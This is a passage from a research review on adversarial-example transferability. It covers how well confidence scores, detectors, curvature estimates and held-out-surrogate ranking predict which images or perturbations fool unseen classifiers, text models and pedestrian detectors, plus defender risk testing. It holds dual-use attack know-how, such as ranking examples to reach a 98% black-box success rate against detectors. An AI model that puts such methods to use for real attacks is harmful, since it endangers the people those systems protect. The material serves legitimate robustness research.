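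Jiang and Chen fixed the rule and its predictions before testing it on seven new ImageNet surrogates. The rule predicted the direction of the effect correctly for all seven, although one effect was too small to distinguish from zero. On CIFAR-100 it was right for only three of seven. Overall, the rule did no better than predicting from how a surrogate was trained, since each method was right in 21 of 27 cases.

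The probe also works better for surrogates than for individual images. Applying the rule to each image separately, instead of using the surrogate's average, did worse by 7.4 and 6.4 points on the two ordinary surrogates closest to the threshold. Jiang and Chen tried to predict which images would change outcome when resizing was on. The change in gradient alignment at the clean image did not predict this in any of the eight pairs of models they checked. A measure based on the target's margin at every step of the attack did better, but typically explained only about 12% of the variance. It also requires access to the target, which a real attacker doesn't have.

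### Could the ranking of images stay the same?

Someone who thinks the source image matters most can accept all these changes in the average rate. Suppose each image has a fixed difficulty, each attack method has a fixed strength, and an example transfers when the strength exceeds the difficulty. Moving from PGD to MI-FGSM would then raise the transfer rate from 21.7% to 67.1% without changing the images' order of difficulty. Someone who argues this way can no longer claim that the image decides the outcome, because a different perturbation can change it, but can still hold that images differ consistently.

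Ozbulak and colleagues provide some support for it. They sorted their images from the largest gap between the two highest class probabilities to the smallest, so the images classified with least confidence came last. The table gives average transfer rates from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50.

| Attack | Most confident tenth | All images | Least confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.7% | 15.0% | 48.6% |
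| PGD | 7.4% | 29.4% | 69.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 53.2% | 68.2% | 81.7% |

Under every attack, adversarial examples made from the images classified with the least confidence transferred most often. The same was true of the other six pairs of models with reported figures. But MI-FGSM examples made from the most confidently classified images transferred more often than PGD examples did on average, so a stronger attack can make up for a difficult image.

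Individual images could change order a great deal within each large group even if the groups themselves stay in the same order. The deepfake study described earlier also provides evidence against a single fixed ranking. Examples made on different surrogates succeeded on complementary subsets of the inputs, so an input that was difficult with one surrogate was often easy with another.

Outcomes for individual images would be a more direct test. If the ranking never changed, every image that transferred under PGD would also transfer under the stronger MI-FGSM. If the two attacks' outcomes were unrelated, about 9% of the images would transfer from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 under PGD but not under MI-FGSM (29.4% × 31.8%). The published averages are compatible with both possibilities.

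Chance would produce some of these reversals even if the ranking were stable, because two runs of the same attack can differ. A good experiment would run each attack many times on each image, with the same limits on L2 and L∞ size, and record every outcome on a panel of targets. It could then measure how strongly the images' average transfer rates correlate between two batches of runs of the same attack, and between runs of different attacks. If both correlations were about 0.9, the ranking would be stable. If the first were 0.9 and the second 0.4, an image's difficulty would depend heavily on the kind of perturbation. Repeating the comparison with different surrogates would show whether difficulty also depends on the surrogate.

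Ozbulak and colleagues have released statistics for every image, so it may already be possible to compare the rankings under their three attacks. But without repeated runs, a low correlation could come from either a real change in the ranking or chance differences between runs.

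## Predicting transfer from the clean image

In the ImageNet study, the images that models classified with the least confidence transferred most often under every attack. If confidence predicts transfer well enough, an attacker could choose promising images before computing any perturbations, and a researcher could identify unusually easy or hard images before running an experiment. Ozbulak and colleagues tested four scores of this kind.

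### Four scores from the class probabilities

An image classifier turns its scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. All four measures use only these probabilities for the unaltered image, and a higher value means a less certain prediction.

- One minus the top probability is the probability that the model gives to all the wrong classes together, since it classifies every source image correctly.
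- Q is the second-largest probability divided by the largest.
- The mean squared error compares the probabilities with the ideal answer, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other 999.
- The Wasserstein distance is the amount of probability that would have to move to reach the ideal answer, multiplied by how far it would have to move.

The table applies three of them to invented predictions. Any probability not shown is spread thinly over other classes.

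| Prediction | Largest probability | Second largest | One minus the largest | Q | Squared error × 1,000 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 3.9 |
| Torn between two classes | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Unsure among many classes | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 2.2 |

One minus the top probability is the same for both unsure predictions, but Q is eight times as high when a single other class is almost as probable as the top class.

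The last column follows from Q. Dividing one exponential by another leaves the exponential of the difference, so Q = e^(−m), where m is the margin. Ranking images on one model from highest to lowest Q is therefore the same as ranking them from smallest to largest margin. Even if Q is computed on the target, it leaves out the rest of the first-order condition (the target's gradient and its angle to the surrogate's), so it should only partly predict transfer.

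### Correlations with the transfer count

Ozbulak and colleagues correlated each score with the transfer count.

| Score | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the top probability | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Q | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Mean squared error | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variance that a straight-line fit explains. One minus the top probability explains 37% of the variance for PGD, 32% for Carlini-Wagner and 18% for MI-FGSM, while Q explains 34%, 32% and 18%. Confidence therefore accounts for about a third of the differences between images under PGD and Carlini-Wagner, and less than a fifth under MI-FGSM.

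A third is a lot for a score that takes only one pass through a classifier to compute. For PGD, the correlation of 0.61 is as strong as the one between the transfer count and the L2 size of the smallest transferring perturbation (−0.61). Ozbulak and colleagues could measure that size only by running all the attacks.

The result for MI-FGSM is probably weaker because its perturbations are much longer and can overcome larger margins. In 15 of the 42 pairs, MI-FGSM examples transferred for more than 90% of the images, which leaves little variation for any score to predict.

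The Wasserstein distance does worst, possibly because of how it treats the classes. It needs a distance between classes, which the paper does not define. The formula places them on a line, and the obvious choice of position is ImageNet's class number. Giving some probability to class 151 instead of class 150 would then be a tiny error, and giving it to class 900 a huge one, even if both classes were equally close rivals. (If the distance compared only the sizes of the probabilities and not their positions, it would be an exact multiple of one minus the top probability, and the two scores would have the same correlations.)

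The paper also doesn't specify which of the seven models supplied the probabilities. This matters because an attacker can compute the scores on a surrogate but may see only labels from the target.

### Predicting a single outcome

The transfer count adds up 42 outcomes, which smooths out much of the unpredictability, but an attacker with one surrogate and one target needs to predict a single outcome. The confidence ranking described earlier used Q, and its transfer rates for seven pairs of models allow a rough estimate of how well Q predicts single outcomes. The table covers six of these pairs, all under PGD.

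| Surrogate → target | Lowest tenth by Q (most certain) | All images | Highest tenth by Q (least certain) | Variance in single outcomes explained by Q (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L → AlexNet | 1.7% | 34.2% | 88.2% | 30% |
| AlexNet → SqueezeNet | 5.6% | 47.8% | 94.0% | 28% |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 5.4% | 27.7% | 73.2% | 19% |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 5.4% | 33.6% | 75.4% | 17% |
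| ViT-B → ViT-L | 27.5% | 44.7% | 72.8% | 6% |
| ViT-L → ViT-B | 52.6% | 67.2% | 86.0% | 4% |

The calculation divides the images into only five groups, so it slightly understates how much the exact value of Q would explain. For the seventh pair, DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the figure is 15% under PGD, 13% under Carlini-Wagner and 3% under MI-FGSM.

Q helps predict transfer when the target is AlexNet or SqueezeNet but is nearly useless between the two transformers. More than half of the images with the most certain predictions still transferred from ViT-L to ViT-B. One possible reason is that the two transformers have well-aligned gradients, so a transferred attack is almost as effective as a direct one and overcomes even a large margin. Another is that the probabilities used to compute Q came from models whose margins differ from those of the transformers.

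### Easy images and hard images

Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that Q identifies easy images more reliably than hard ones. When they removed the tenth of the images with the highest Q and the tenth with the lowest, transfer fell slightly and the remaining images needed slightly larger perturbations. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 under PGD, the average transfer rate fell from 27.7% to 24.8%, because the high-Q images had been 45 points above the average and the low-Q images only 22 points below it.

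But when the average is 27.7%, a group can be at most 27.7 points below it and up to 72.3 points above it. So the asymmetry may have more to do with how rare transfer was than with Q. The results for more successful attacks fit this explanation. Carlini-Wagner examples transferred from AlexNet to SqueezeNet 68.4% of the time, and removing both groups raised the average to 70.0%. Under MI-FGSM, the average rose for four of the seven pairs and fell for three.

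### A detector for attackable images

In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) trained small networks to predict attackability better than confidence does. Attackability is how small a perturbation can be and still change a model's prediction when that model is attacked directly. They call an image attackable on a model if an FGSM perturbation smaller than 0.05 changes the predicted label, and robust if the change takes a perturbation larger than 0.39. An image is universally attackable if it is attackable on every model in a given set.

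They built and tested the detector in five steps, once for CIFAR-10 and once for CIFAR-100:

1. They set aside 10,000 of the dataset's 50,000 training images.
2. For each of these images, they found the smallest FGSM perturbation that changed the label on each of three classifiers (a VGG-19, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet), and recorded whether the image was attackable on that classifier.
3. For each classifier, they trained a network with one hidden layer to predict this from the classifier's encoding of the clean image, which is the list of numbers that it computes before its final classification stage.
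4. For a new image, they averaged the probabilities from the three networks.
5. They tested these predictions on 10,000 new images and a fourth classifier, a Wide-ResNet, which had played no part in the training.

Step 4 also raises the average to a power of at least 1, because fewer images can be attackable on four models than on three. This doesn't change the order of the images, so it had no effect on the scores, which Raina and Gales reported at each method's best threshold.

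To find robust images, they trained a second set of networks in the same way. They also repeated the test with PGD in place of FGSM, without retraining. PGD is stronger, so they lowered the thresholds to 0.03 for attackable images and 0.10 for robust ones.

The results use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that the method was right to flag) and recall (the share of the images it should flag that it does flag): F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The baseline in the table is the average confidence of the three known classifiers.

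| Images to find | Dataset | FGSM: confidence | FGSM: detector | PGD: confidence | PGD: detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable on all four models | CIFAR-10 | 0.643 | 0.682 | 0.754 | 0.777 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.827 | 0.831 | 0.871 | 0.893 |
| Attackable on the Wide-ResNet but not on all three others | CIFAR-10 | 0.209 | 0.206 | 0.245 | 0.261 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.261 | 0.271 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
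| Attackable on the Wide-ResNet only | CIFAR-10 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Robust on all four models | CIFAR-10 | 0.090 | 0.251 | 0.008 | 0.048 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.074 | 0.565 | 0.006 | 0.233 |

For universally attackable images, the detector scores only 0.004 to 0.039 higher than confidence. The scores are high partly because these images are common. Flagging every image gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of images that are universally attackable, so if half of them were, the F1 score would be 0.67.

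Neither method can find the images that are attackable on the Wide-ResNet alone. The Wide-ResNet's own confidence did no better on CIFAR-100, or on CIFAR-10 under PGD, where all three methods had identical scores. One would expect such ties if the best each method could do was flag every image. In that case, the CIFAR-100 score of 0.006 under PGD would mean that about 0.3% of the images were attackable on the Wide-ResNet alone.

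The detector's clear advantage is in finding robust images, though its scores there are still low. Confidence does very badly at this, probably because it contains no information about the gradient. A model can be very confident about an image and still be easy to fool if its scores change steeply around that image. The encoding may carry some information about that steepness. Raina and Gales conclude that uncertainty is an inadequate stand-in for distance to a decision boundary.

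The detector works on PGD because the images that are easy to attack with FGSM are mostly easy to attack with PGD too. On the three known classifiers, the rank correlation between the smallest FGSM and PGD perturbations was between 0.84 and 0.95. Four other attacks, including Carlini-Wagner, had correlations with FGSM of at least 0.82. This is good evidence that images keep roughly the same order of difficulty across attacks, but only for direct attacks on one model.

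### Attackable on every model, but no transfer

An image can be easy to attack on every model even when the adversarial examples made from it don't transfer. Suppose an image has two pixels, both with a value of 0.52. Model A calls it a cat if the first pixel is above 0.5, and model B calls it a cat if the second pixel is. Lowering the first pixel by 0.03 fools A, and lowering the second by 0.03 fools B. Neither change transfers, because each leaves the pixel that the other model uses unchanged.

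In the first-order condition, this is the case where both margins are small but the cosine between the gradients is zero. Tramèr and colleagues produced a similar case with the altered digits described earlier.

If an adversarial perturbation of size ε made on a surrogate also fools the target, then the smallest perturbation of that image that fools the target is at most ε. An image's adversarial examples can therefore transfer only if the target can be fooled within the perturbation budget, though this doesn't guarantee transfer. A reliable detector of robust images would rule out transfer for the images it flagged, whatever surrogate the attacker used.

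The robust images in this experiment don't quite meet that standard. Raina and Gales defined them by the smallest perturbation that one attack could find, and a better attack may find a smaller one. They also never tested an example made on one classifier against another, so their results don't show how often examples made from universally attackable images transfer. Those examples probably transfer more often than average, since such images tend to have small margins on many models.

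### Text attacks disagree about which inputs are easy

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the experiment on text and got a very different result. They used film reviews labelled positive or negative and tweets labelled with one of six emotions. The attacks replace words in ways meant to preserve the meaning, and the size of a perturbation measures how much the meaning changes. BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa were the known language models, and Electra was the unseen one.

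When the training and test data both came from the TextFooler attack, the detector was much better at finding universally attackable texts than a baseline that used the known models' average confidence. It scored 0.281 on the reviews and 0.435 on the tweets, compared with 0.110 and 0.300 for the baseline. When the test data came from another attack, BAE, both methods scored 0.555 on the reviews and 0.582 on the tweets.

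The rank correlation between the smallest TextFooler and BAE perturbations was between 0.03 and 0.17, whereas all the image attacks had correlations of at least 0.82. The low correlation may be partly due to measurement, because TextFooler limits two kinds of distance and BAE only one. But the attacks also differed in which reviews they succeeded on. Four attacks each fooled BERT on 64% to 81% of the reviews it had classified correctly, and at least one of the four succeeded on 96.1%. That figure would have been 80.7%, the rate of the best single attack, if the same reviews had been easy for every attack, and 99.7% if the attacks' successes had been independent. Results were similar for the other three language models, so the successes were closer to independent than to what we would expect if each review had a fixed difficulty.

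Raina and Gales attribute this to the word changes that each attack allows. BAE takes its replacements from a language model, while another attack takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. A review is easy to attack if a permitted replacement changes the prediction, and a different attack may permit no such replacement. Most image attacks, by contrast, can change any pixel by any amount within the budget, so they choose from much the same set of perturbations. The stable order of difficulty among images may therefore depend on this overlap.

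### Estimating difficulty for a person detector

*Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (September 2026) covers the gradient, which confidence leaves out. Xu, Wang and Lu tried to predict how many steps an attack on a given street scene would need to make an object detector, such as one in a self-driving car, miss a pedestrian.

Their margin g is the logarithm of the detector's confidence in a person minus the logarithm of the threshold for reporting one. The person disappears when g falls below zero. Let b be the length of the margin's gradient, and κ the curvature in the direction in which the margin falls fastest. After a step of length r in that direction, the margin is roughly

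g − br + ½κr²

Setting this to zero and solving for r gives the estimated distance to the point where the detector misses the person:

r = 2g / (b + √(b² − 2κg))

With no curvature, the estimated distance is g / b, the margin divided by the gradient length. If g = 0.4 and b = 1.5, the distance is 0.27, and a curvature of 1 raises it to 0.30. Xu and colleagues call the estimate Quad-CLEVER, after an older robustness score. A scene's score is the lowest estimate for any person in it, because Xu and colleagues count the attack as successful once one person disappears.

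They compared these scores with the number of steps before the first success, using the YOLOv8s detector and two sets of street scenes. The rank correlations were 0.975 and 0.922 for PGD, and 0.607 and 0.701 for TOG, an attack designed for object detectors. Largely the same scenes were difficult for both attacks. The hardest fifth for PGD and the hardest fifth for TOG shared 71% of their scenes on one dataset and 80% on the other, compared with 20% expected by chance.

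The near-perfect correlation for PGD is less surprising given that PGD moves downhill in small steps, each of size 0.005 in this experiment. The number of steps is therefore close to a direct measurement of the distance that the formula estimates. For example, a distance of 0.30 takes about 60 steps.

Xu and colleagues state that they predict the effort of an attack, not transfer. They computed every score on the detector under attack, with full access to its gradients, and did not test the altered scenes on a second detector. An attacker without access to the target could compute the score only on a surrogate. Even with the target's own gradient, the formula gives the distance in the worst direction for the target, and a transferred perturbation may point in a different direction.

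## Predicting transfer from the finished adversarial example

The scores in the previous section need only the clean image or the gradient of the model under attack. An attacker who has already made an adversarial example can also try it on other models before sending it to the target. *Transferability Ranking of Adversarial Examples* (Levy, Elovici and Mirsky, 2022) turned this idea into a method for ranking examples. An expanded version, with Guy Amit as a fourth author, appeared in a journal in October 2024.

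### Expected transferability

The attacker doesn't have the target but usually knows something about it, such as its task or the kind of data it learned from. Levy and colleagues write F for the set of all models that fit this knowledge, and treat the target as a random draw from F. The expected transferability of an adversarial example x′ with correct label y is the probability that such a model mislabels it:

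S(x′) = P(f(x′) ≠ y), with f drawn at random from F

This is almost the same as q in the source-share formula, except that q also requires the example to fool the surrogate.

Nobody can test every model in F, so Levy and colleagues use a small sample. The attacker makes the example on one surrogate, runs it on n held-out surrogates that played no part in making it, and calculates the share of them that it fools:

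S(x′) ≈ (1/n) Σ [f_j(x′) ≠ y]

The bracket equals 1 if held-out surrogate j gives a wrong label and 0 otherwise.

With few held-out surrogates, many examples get the same score. Three surrogates allow only four scores (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), and adding more is slow, since training a single ResNet-50 on ImageNet can take four days. Even ten may not be enough. If 1,000 examples fool all ten, an attacker who wants the best 100 can't use the scores to choose them.

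Levy and colleagues therefore replace each yes-or-no vote with a probability:

S(x′) = (1/n) Σ (1 − p_j(y | x′))

Here p_j(y | x′) is the probability that held-out surrogate j still gives to the correct class. They call this score heuristic expected transferability.

The table shows both scores for four invented examples. The task has two classes, so an example fools a model when the model gives the correct class a probability below 0.5.

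| Example | Probability of the correct class on three held-out surrogates | Share fooled | Heuristic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.40, 0.45, 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.02, 0.06, 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| D | 0.45, 0.40, 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

A and B get the same number of votes, as do C and D, but the heuristic score differs within each pair. C also has a higher heuristic score than B, although B fools more surrogates, because B only narrowly fools each one. Levy and colleagues compared the two scores using three held-out ResNet-50s and found that ranking by the heuristic score gave better examples, especially near the top.

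The heuristic score does not estimate the chance of success, because with many classes a model can give the correct class a probability of 0.4 and still choose it. If nearly every probability from the held-out surrogates is close to 0 or 1, the score is nearly the same as a vote among them.

### Transferability at k

An attacker who can send only k examples will send the k with the highest scores. Transferability at k is the share of those k that fool the target. Suppose the target in the example above mislabels A and C but not B or D. The heuristic score ranks A and C highest, so its transferability at 2 is 100%. The votes rank A and B highest, which gives 50%. At k = 4 the attacker sends all four examples, so both rankings give the ordinary transfer rate of 50%.

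The best possible ranking puts every example that fools the target first. If 20% of all examples transfer, then 100% of the top k transfer for any k up to a fifth of the examples, and 50% transfer when k is two fifths of them. Levy and colleagues report this upper bound alongside their results.

### Ranking different images

In their 2022 experiments, Levy and colleagues, like Katzir and Elovici before them, used networks of one design that differed only in their initial parameters. On ImageNet, they used ten ResNet-50s: one to make the examples, three to rank them and six as targets. They made one PGD example from each of 37,729 correctly classified images. A randomly chosen example fooled a target about 20% of the time, but the highest-ranked ones almost always did.

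The journal version made the task harder by using five different architectures: DenseNet-121, EfficientNet, ResNet-18 and two vision transformers, ViT and Swin. It covers ImageNet, CIFAR-10, chest X-rays and road signs. Levy and colleagues ranked the examples using three held-out surrogates. None shared the target's architecture, except that the panel for ViT targets included a ViT of another size. PGD could change each pixel by up to 1/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on the other datasets. The table averages their reported results over the 25 surrogate-target pairs for each dataset.

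| Dataset | All examples | Top 5% | Top 10% | Top 20% | Upper bound for top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 33% | 98% | 95% | 88% | 100% |
| Chest X-rays | 42% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 29% | 84% | 76% | 65% | 90% |
| Road signs | 13% | 59% | 45% | 35% | 45% |

In five of the 25 pairs, the surrogate and target belong to the same family. Without those pairs, the ImageNet figures are 31% for all examples, 98% for the top 5%, 94% for the top 10% and 86% for the top 20%, so the method does not depend on guessing the target's design. It also worked about as well for examples made with FGSM or momentum.

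The abstract's claim that transfer success reached 100% in some scenarios holds under narrower conditions than it suggests. In the 2022 version, the five highest-ranked CIFAR-10 examples fooled every target with all four attacks tested, but for three of those attacks a random example succeeded at least 92% of the time. In the journal version, the top 5% of PGD examples on ImageNet reached 100% for only one pair of models, from a Swin model to a smaller one. The other 100% PGD results for the top 5% came from X-ray models and road-sign models. In the X-ray results, both models in each pair had the same architecture, and at least 95% of all examples transferred anyway. For some of the road-sign pairs, the top 5% was apparently just two images.

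Levy and colleagues compared their method with two scores computed from the clean image on a single surrogate. One was the model's lack of confidence in the correct class, and the other was how much random noise changed that confidence. Across different architectures, they found that these scores gave a useful ranking in only 45 of 100 combinations, and then only for the single top-ranked image. The scores did much better in the 2022 experiments, where all the networks had the same design. There, the top fifth by either score fooled the target 88% of the time under FGSM, compared with 56% for all examples and nearly 100% for the top fifth by the heuristic score. An image that is easy to attack on one network is therefore usually easy to attack on others of the same design, but finding one that is easy to attack on an unfamiliar design takes a more varied set of surrogates.

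### Ranking perturbations of one image

In the results so far, each image had one perturbation, so a high score could be due to the image or the perturbation. Levy and colleagues also studied an attacker who must use a particular image, such as one patient's scan, and can choose only the perturbation.

The cleanest test is in the 2022 version, where Levy and colleagues made five PGD perturbations of every correctly classified CIFAR-10 test image and used three held-out ResNet-18s to rank them. The highest-ranked perturbation fooled the target model 89.0% of the time, compared with 81.1% for one chosen at random. Picking a successful perturbation whenever at least one of the five worked would have given 94.6%.

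These figures also say something about the source image. For 5.4% of the images, none of the five perturbations transferred. If every perturbation had the same 81.1% chance regardless of the image, all five would fail on only about 0.02% of images. So the images clearly differ. But perturbations of the same image differ too, since at least 17% of the images must have had both a success and a failure among their five. (If an image either always transferred or never did, the upper bound would equal the random rate.)

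Because the five perturbations overlap, trying all of them is about as effective as trying 1.8 unrelated images. That many images, each with an 81.1% success rate, would give an attacker the same 94.6% chance that at least one works. If the images' success rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for rates between 0 and 1, the image explains about half of the variance in individual outcomes.

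### Images give the larger gain

The two tasks are hard to compare directly because an attacker can choose from thousands of images but only five perturbations. Picking one perturbation out of five is about as selective as keeping the top 20% of images, which allows a rougher but fairer comparison on the same kind of CIFAR-10 network.

| Choice | Attack | Random choice | After ranking | Share of failures removed (calculated) |
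|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five perturbations | PGD | 81.1% | 89.0% | 42% |
| Top 20% of images | PGD | 92.0% | 100.0% | nearly all |
| Top 20% of images | FGSM | 55.5% | 99.6% | 99% |

The random rates for PGD differ, probably because the attack settings did. Even so, ranking images removed a far larger share of the failures than ranking perturbations. Part of this gap was unavoidable because some images had no perturbation that worked, so even a perfect choice of perturbations would have removed only 71% of the failures.

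The journal version supports the same conclusion with 27 perturbations per image. Levy and colleagues describe the improvement from choosing the best perturbation as modest and smaller than that from choosing images.

Levy and colleagues also make a much stronger claim, that ranking perturbations raises success from 30% or less to 70% or more. The tables behind this claim combine ranking perturbations with ranking images. The researchers first picked the best perturbation for each of 100 images, then ranked the images and reported success for the top 5, 10 and 20. On ImageNet, average success was 98%, 93% and 83%. Ranking images with only one perturbation each had given 98%, 95% and 88%. A hundred images is a small sample, but there is no sign that also choosing the perturbation improved success.

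The variation in transfer that held-out surrogates can predict is therefore mostly between images, at least when the perturbations come from one attack on one surrogate. Repeated PGD runs may produce perturbations too similar for choosing among them to help much. Using several attacks or surrogates would give an attacker more varied candidates, but nobody has compared the two tasks under those conditions.

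### Is transfer impossible to predict?

Katzir and Elovici called predicting transfer practically impossible, but a year later Elovici co-authored the paper that introduced the ranking method. In January 2025, *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* still cited the earlier claim as evidence that writers often overstate the practical importance of transfer.

The two papers mostly answer different questions. Katzir and Elovici assume an attacker who needs certainty, and argue that even an 80% chance of getting past an airport camera is too low, while Levy and colleagues assume one who wants the best available odds. The top-ranked 5% of ImageNet examples fooled a target with a different architecture about 98% of the time, so roughly one in 43 still failed. Ranking can't provide certainty, but 98% is much higher than 31%, and an attacker who would refuse a one-in-five risk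 might accept one in 43.

Katzir and Elovici measured surrogate agreement by comparing two adversarial examples, one made on each surrogate. In ranking, one finished example is tested on several models, so they also did not test the kind of prediction used in ranking.

Their own figures suggest that ranking would have worked on their CIFAR-10 networks, which mostly agreed about each example. Yes-or-no results from three networks would explain about 84% of the variance in outcomes on a fourth network of the same kind on CIFAR-10, and about 31% on MNIST. So an attacker with three networks of the same design as the target could have predicted most outcomes on CIFAR-10, but far fewer on MNIST.

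The airport example is a hard case for ranking too, because the attacker has to use their own face. They can choose only between perturbations, and ranking helps least with that choice. Ranking is much more useful to someone who has a thousand pieces of malware and needs to get just one past a detector.

### When the target is a different kind of model

The remaining disagreement is about targets unlike any of the held-out surrogates. Expected transferability is an average over F, so it is useful only if the target could plausibly belong to F. In the journal experiments, every model was a neural network trained on the same images as the target, so the architecture was almost the only thing the attacker didn't know about the target.

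Even a small change to the target can make the ranking fail. In 2022, Levy and colleagues repeated the test with five perturbations per image on targets that first compressed or resized the input. They also tried targets with another architecture. In the second ranking method below, the attacker applies random changes like compression and resizing to each example before running it on the held-out surrogates.

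| Target | Random choice | Ranked without the changes | Ranked with the changes | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified ResNet-18 | 81.1% | 89.0% | – | 94.6% |
| Compresses the image (JPEG) | 35.4% | 35.7% | 52.4% | 63.4% |
| Resizes the image | 35.5% | 37.0% | 44.2% | 52.2% |
| Wide-ResNet | 81.5% | 88.2% | 89.6% | 94.6% |

Changing the architecture had little effect, but compression removed almost all of the benefit. The choice of perturbation mattered more under compression than without it, since the upper bound was 28 points above the random rate. But an attacker who did not know about the compression could not tell which one to choose. This supports Katzir and Elovici's warning that tests in the attacker's lab may not carry over to the real system, although an attacker who knew which changes the system made could recover much of the loss.

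Their strongest evidence is the weak correlation between how many neural networks and how many random forests an example fools. Ranking examples by how many networks they fool might still have helped to find ones that fool forests, since examples that fool a network usually fool most forests too, but ranking them by how many forests they fool would have been almost useless for finding ones that fool networks.

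The set-up in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) would allow a similar test. The study made adversarial examples on a VGG-16 network and ran them on classifiers that use hand-designed descriptions of edges instead of learned features. But it used only one surrogate and measured the overall drop in accuracy, so it did not test whether a panel of neural networks could pick out the examples that fool such a classifier.

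### Other signals from a single example

Newer proposals for judging single examples are less well tested than the heuristic score. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) returns to voting and treats a sentence as likely to transfer if it fools at least half of the surrogates. It demonstrates this rule on one financial sentence, in which the attack replaced "poor" with "short". The altered sentence fooled two of three surrogates, and a fourth model, XLM-RoBERTa, then gave the wrong label with 50.2% confidence. One barely successful example is little evidence of how reliable the rule is.

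*SCOOTER* (2025) found that how noticeable an adversarial change is to people is largely unrelated to how many other models it fools. The attacks it tested had no limit on pixel changes. People rated how noticeable the alterations were, and the researchers counted how many of four additional classifiers each image fooled. Visibility is therefore a poor substitute for trying the example on other models.

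### Estimating risk as a defender

A company can also use these ideas to measure how exposed its own model is. It can test examples directly on the target, so it doesn't need to predict whether a particular one will transfer, but it can't know which surrogate an attacker will use. Levy and colleagues recommend measuring transferability at k, with the examples ranked on surrogates, because real attackers will pick their best examples. In their ImageNet tests, the average success rate was 31%, but the top 5% of examples succeeded 98% of the time, so a defender who reported the average would have badly underestimated an attacker who used only those.

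Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that testing every attack from every possible surrogate is infeasible, so a defender should pick surrogates that cover as many different weaknesses as possible. They write for organizations that must document the robustness of their systems under new rules such as the EU AI Act.

They propose to do this with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similarly two networks process the same inputs. For each network, one records how alike its internal responses are for every pair of test images. CKA compares the two resulting tables and gives a score from 0 to 1. The proposed test has these requirements:

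- at least three surrogates, and preferably five or more;
- at least one that is similar to the target, with a CKA of about 0.55 or higher;
- at least one that is dissimilar, with a CKA of about 0.35 or lower.

The defender then attacks the target from each surrogate and uses regression to estimate the risk from untested surrogates. Attacks from the similar surrogates should succeed most, and attacks from the dissimilar ones may reveal weaknesses that the others don't.

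Cox and Bunzel ran no experiments on this procedure. The evidence for it comes from *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025), which compared many convolutional networks. A decision-tree model predicted the success rates of transferred black-box and Carlini-Wagner attacks with over 90% accuracy. The prediction is for a whole set of images, so a defender can't use it to identify which images are at risk. Success rates also varied widely for some of the other transferred attacks, and Klause and Bunzel say only that such predictions may be viable under certain conditions.

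The suggested thresholds may also be hard to meet. Most convolutional architectures have a CKA between 0.32 and 0.57 with one another, so a defender would need surrogates near the two ends of that range. Cox and Bunzel do advise adjusting the thresholds to the application.

A surrogate's robustness to attack is a poor substitute for its similarity to the target when predicting transfer. Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under a strong direct attack and used models from each tenth of the ranking as surrogates. For every transfer attack they tried, the surrogate's accuracy had a correlation between −0.5 and 0.5 with the attack's success against the targets. They conclude that robustness is not a significant factor in choosing among defended surrogates. A correlation of 0.5 would not be negligible, but it could easily arise by chance if they tested only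 one surrogate from each tenth.

The kind of similarity that matters may also depend on the attack. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, a shared backbone mattered most for one attack, but shared pretraining and training data mattered more for the other. A defender who chose surrogates by architecture alone could therefore miss the most dangerous models under the second attack. According to the paper, weak transfer from any single surrogate should not be treated as evidence that the target is robust.

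## How the choice of test images changes reported transfer rates

Most transfer studies on ImageNet attack only a small sample of its validation images to save computing power. Ozbulak and colleagues surveyed the literature and found that the most common sample size was 1,000. They then tested how much a transfer rate depends on which 1,000 images a researcher draws.

### Ten thousand random draws

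"Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks" tests how much results vary with the choice of images. It draws 1,000 images at random, 10,000 times, from the 19,025 that all seven of its models classify correctly, and counts how many of the adversarial examples made from each draw transferred. The average across draws closely matched the full set, but the lowest and highest draws differed by up to 12.5 percentage points in transfer rate, 1.01 in average L2 perturbation size and 0.03 in average L∞ perturbation size. The paper concludes that two studies can reach conflicting results even if both choose their images at random.

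The 12.5-point gap comes from PGD examples made on ViT-B and tested on ViT-L. Their transfer rate averaged 44.7% and ranged from 38.7% to 51.2% across draws of test images. The supplement reports a slightly larger gap of 13.6 points for examples made on AlexNet and tested on SqueezeNet.

Ozbulak and colleagues did not compare these gaps with what chance would produce. If a fraction p of all images transfer, the rate in a random sample of n images has a standard deviation of about

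√(p(1 − p) / n)

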